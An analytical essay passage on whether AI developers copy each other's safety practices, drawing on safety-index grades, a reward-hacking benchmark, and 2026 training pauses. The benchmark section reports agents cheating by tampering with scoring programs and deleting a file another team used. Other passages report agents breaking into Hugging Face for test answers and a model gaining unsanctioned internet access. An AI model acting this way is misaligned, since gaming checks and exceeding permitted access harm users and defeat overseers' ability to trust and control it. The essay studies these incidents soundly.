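OpenAI has acknowledged that its written reports on models parallel Anthropic's policy. The companies' vocabulary also suggests borrowing. Anthropic used the term "Capability Thresholds" and Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon's later framework uses "Critical Capability Thresholds".

Amazon's wording could resemble its competitors' because they all drew on METR, not because Amazon copied them. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If companies and a regulator take advice from the same organisation, their documents will tend to look alike even if no company studies its rivals. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure, which spreads through a profession.

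### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and averages the results. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero. The institute has published four editions of these grades, and the table shows the first and the two most recent. The 2024 column comes from a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum and gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

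| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
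| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The spread in grades widened between the two recent editions, mostly because weaker companies fell. Anthropic kept its C+, and OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by only 0.02 points. Meta rose one step, from D to D+. Z.ai fell one step, and xAI and DeepSeek fell two. The gap had apparently been growing before that. Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which is the institute's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition, has "Top Performers Widen the Gap" in its headline.

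Since 2024, some companies have moved closer to the leader, Anthropic, while others have fallen further behind. In 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at least two steps below Anthropic, and Meta was five below. By 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were one step below and Meta was three, even though Anthropic had also moved up a step. Meta was apparently the only company to fail in 2024, so xAI and Z.ai must have been at most four steps below Anthropic then. They are now six and five steps below, respectively.

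Anthropic, the leader, saw its grade go up, and most of the weakest companies' grades went down. The opposite should have happened if comparison were pulling every company towards the median. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also rose, which fits the more hopeful idea that lagging companies catch up with better ones, but the index can't show whether comparison caused it.

### How far the grades are comparable

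The institute kept 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two, on serious safety incidents and on military use. Both belong to the current harms area, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Lowering a company's grade in that area by a full letter would lower its overall score by only about 0.17 points. If the grade boundaries stayed the same, xAI's overall score fell by at least 0.35 points, so the new indicators probably don't explain the whole drop.

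The panel also gained a member, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area. This could easily cause a change of one step.

Disclosure is a more serious problem, because the reviewers rely on what companies publish or tell them. The five companies that answered the institute's 2026 survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise a company's grade. For the first time, xAI didn't answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may be due to the reviewers having less information, rather than to a change in xAI's practices.

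The median also depends on which companies are included, so it can change even when no company changes its practices. Among the eight companies in both recent editions, the median score in 2026 was 1.10. Adding Mistral lowers it to 0.88.

### Coming first with a C+

The institute's reviewers grade companies against a fixed scale, not against each other, so Anthropic could rank first overall with only a C+. The institute concluded that even the best companies "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations". Anthropic and OpenAI share the top grade, a D+, for preparing for extreme risks from future AI. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

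The industry median is a D-, so a company that measured itself against the median would be aiming for that grade. Meta, with a D+, could truthfully tell its board that it does better than most of its competitors, and the board might easily take that as good news.

The grades are only experts' opinions of a company's practices, but they show that a high rank may mean little. One reviewer complained that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences were marginal for the largest risks.

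Companies are also at a similarly low level on some safety practices, and comparing them with each other would never reveal these shared omissions. The reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models they graded. These trials measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, either.

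### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The index mostly grades what companies write and disclose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, tests how those companies' models behave. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

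Gray Swan tested 20 models. The rates below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
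| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so developers haven't converged by this measure. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The order of developers only partly matches the index, in which Google DeepMind is close behind OpenAI.

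Differences within a company can be almost as large as those between companies. Google DeepMind's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Someone comparing Google DeepMind with xAI would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they chose Gemini 4 Neon or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Judging by the numbering, Flash appears to be the older model, so some of the difference may be improvement over time.

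A low rate of reward hacking also needn't result from comparison with competitors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, which is a form of reward hacking. The incident gave OpenAI a strong reason of its own to reduce cheating before it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The tracker is too new to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. InternetUA reports that the tracker is partly intended to help developers set common safety standards. The experiments with public rankings of spam give some reason to expect the worst performers to improve, though perhaps only on what the test measures.

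### Similar moves on weapons and pause pledges

Companies' actions can be better evidence than their documents of who follows whom, because actions have dates and require resources. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections against misuse for weapons, and OpenAI has taken similar precautions with its models, so one company may appear to have followed the other's example.

But according to METR's comparison, OpenAI had already judged from its own tests that models such as deep research, which it released before Opus 4, were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. Two companies whose models reach the same level of capability at about the same time will probably add similar safeguards, whether or not they watch each other.

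The leading companies have also become less careful in similar ways. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous limit. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs within six months. One reviewer thought Anthropic's later retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

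This is the best evidence that leading companies lowered their safety standards together. But it shows only the order of events, and the commercial pressure on all four companies could also explain the pattern. The overall grades barely reflected the change. Anthropic kept its C+ while weakening one of its most important promises, because the index averages that promise with dozens of other items.

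### The pauses and delays of 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that this support was conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first. In the following six months, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally stopped some of their work.

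| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward |
| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower AI development |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
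| November | Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models and postpones training its next one until at least January |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the postponement, and OpenAI calls for shared safety standards on the same day |

OpenAI's pauses can be explained without reference to competitors. The first followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the second, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

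Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by events inside the company. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developents intend). It is unclear from Amodei's essay whether Anthropic was following OpenAI's example, responding to public concern or acting on what he had argued in September.

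OpenAI's article on 30 November was probably not a reaction to Anthropic's announcement the same day, unless OpenAI knew about it beforehand. 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman urged companies to set safety standards together. According to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI mainly proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. The company also said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The report mentions no new pause to match Anthropic's.

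The two companies therefore differ more in what they do than in what they say. Both want rules that would apply to everyone, which would remove the disadvantage of being careful alone. It is too early to tell whether other developers will copy Anthropic's delay, because the delay became public only at the end of November.

### How much the delay achieves

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety work, which is also a substantial sacrifice.

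A six-week delay may reduce the danger much less than it hurts the company. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, around 5 to 7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

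He expects more from another of Anthropic's new practices, an experimental waiting period. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. If developers kept doing this while AI was rapidly accelerating its own development, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A competitor that copied only the training delay would be adopting the practice he expects to help less.

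Even if every company adopted both, Lifland wouldn't consider their practice adequate. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small while development continues. They agree that companies should slow down, but disagree greatly about how much.

### Other reasons for companies to look alike

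At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more have since joined them. Their promise probably explains much of the growth from three frameworks to twelve. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, which looks more like working towards the same date than copying one another. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, and at least eight of the twenty companies that made the promise still had no framework on METR's list in December 2025.

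New laws can't explain companies' first safety frameworks, because California's requirement to publish one took effect only in January 2026. They better explain later revisions. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. All five are American or have American owners, while the four companies without a framework are Chinese or French.

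Governments have also restricted particular models. The institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Both companies held back models because of the same department, not because they were imitating each other.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the industry to racing drivers who slow down behind a safety car, although the companies had made no formal agreement. It cited a White House plan to examine advanced models before their wide release, and a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body that would test every company's models. Companies that expect such checks have a reason to slow down at the same time.

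Staff carry practices with them when they change employers. Amodei, for example, worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. He thinks new recruits help to spread good practices, and that customers and the media sometimes do too. If he is right, companies are competing for people who care about safety rather than assuming that their rivals know best. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

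A practice can also spread through government after one company adopts it. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Amodei notes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. If other developers now give outside evaluators such access, Anthropic's example, the accord and persuasion by the evaluators may all have contributed.

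### What would show that companies imitate one another

The most useful data would record how capable each company's model was when the company adopted a safeguard. Suppose one developer adds a safeguard when its model scores 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a second developer adds the same safeguard two months later. If the second developer's model has also just reached 60, a shared threat explains the timing well. If it scores only 40, the second developer probably acted because the first had.

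Companies not covered by a law offer another test of imitation. If Mistral or DeepSeek adopted a new safeguard soon after the American developers did, with no legal duty and no similar incident of its own, imitation would be a more likely explanation. Records of staff moves could show whether new hires bring practices with them. Comparing successive versions of the frameworks line by line could show which company used a phrase first, though researchers would also have to check whether the companies took it from METR's documents.

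Internal documents would be better still, because they can show whether managers discussed a competitor before deciding. Evaluators working inside several companies are well placed to see them. California also requires developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, which could provide some evidence if companies give their real reasons.

To find out whether comparison weakens the best companies' safety practices, researchers would need to follow those companies after they learn they are ahead. Gray Swan has just told OpenAI that its models cheat least. If OpenAI's cheating rate rises in later releases while its competitors' rates fall, and Gray Swan keeps the test equally hard, that would be a first sign that both are moving towards the middle.
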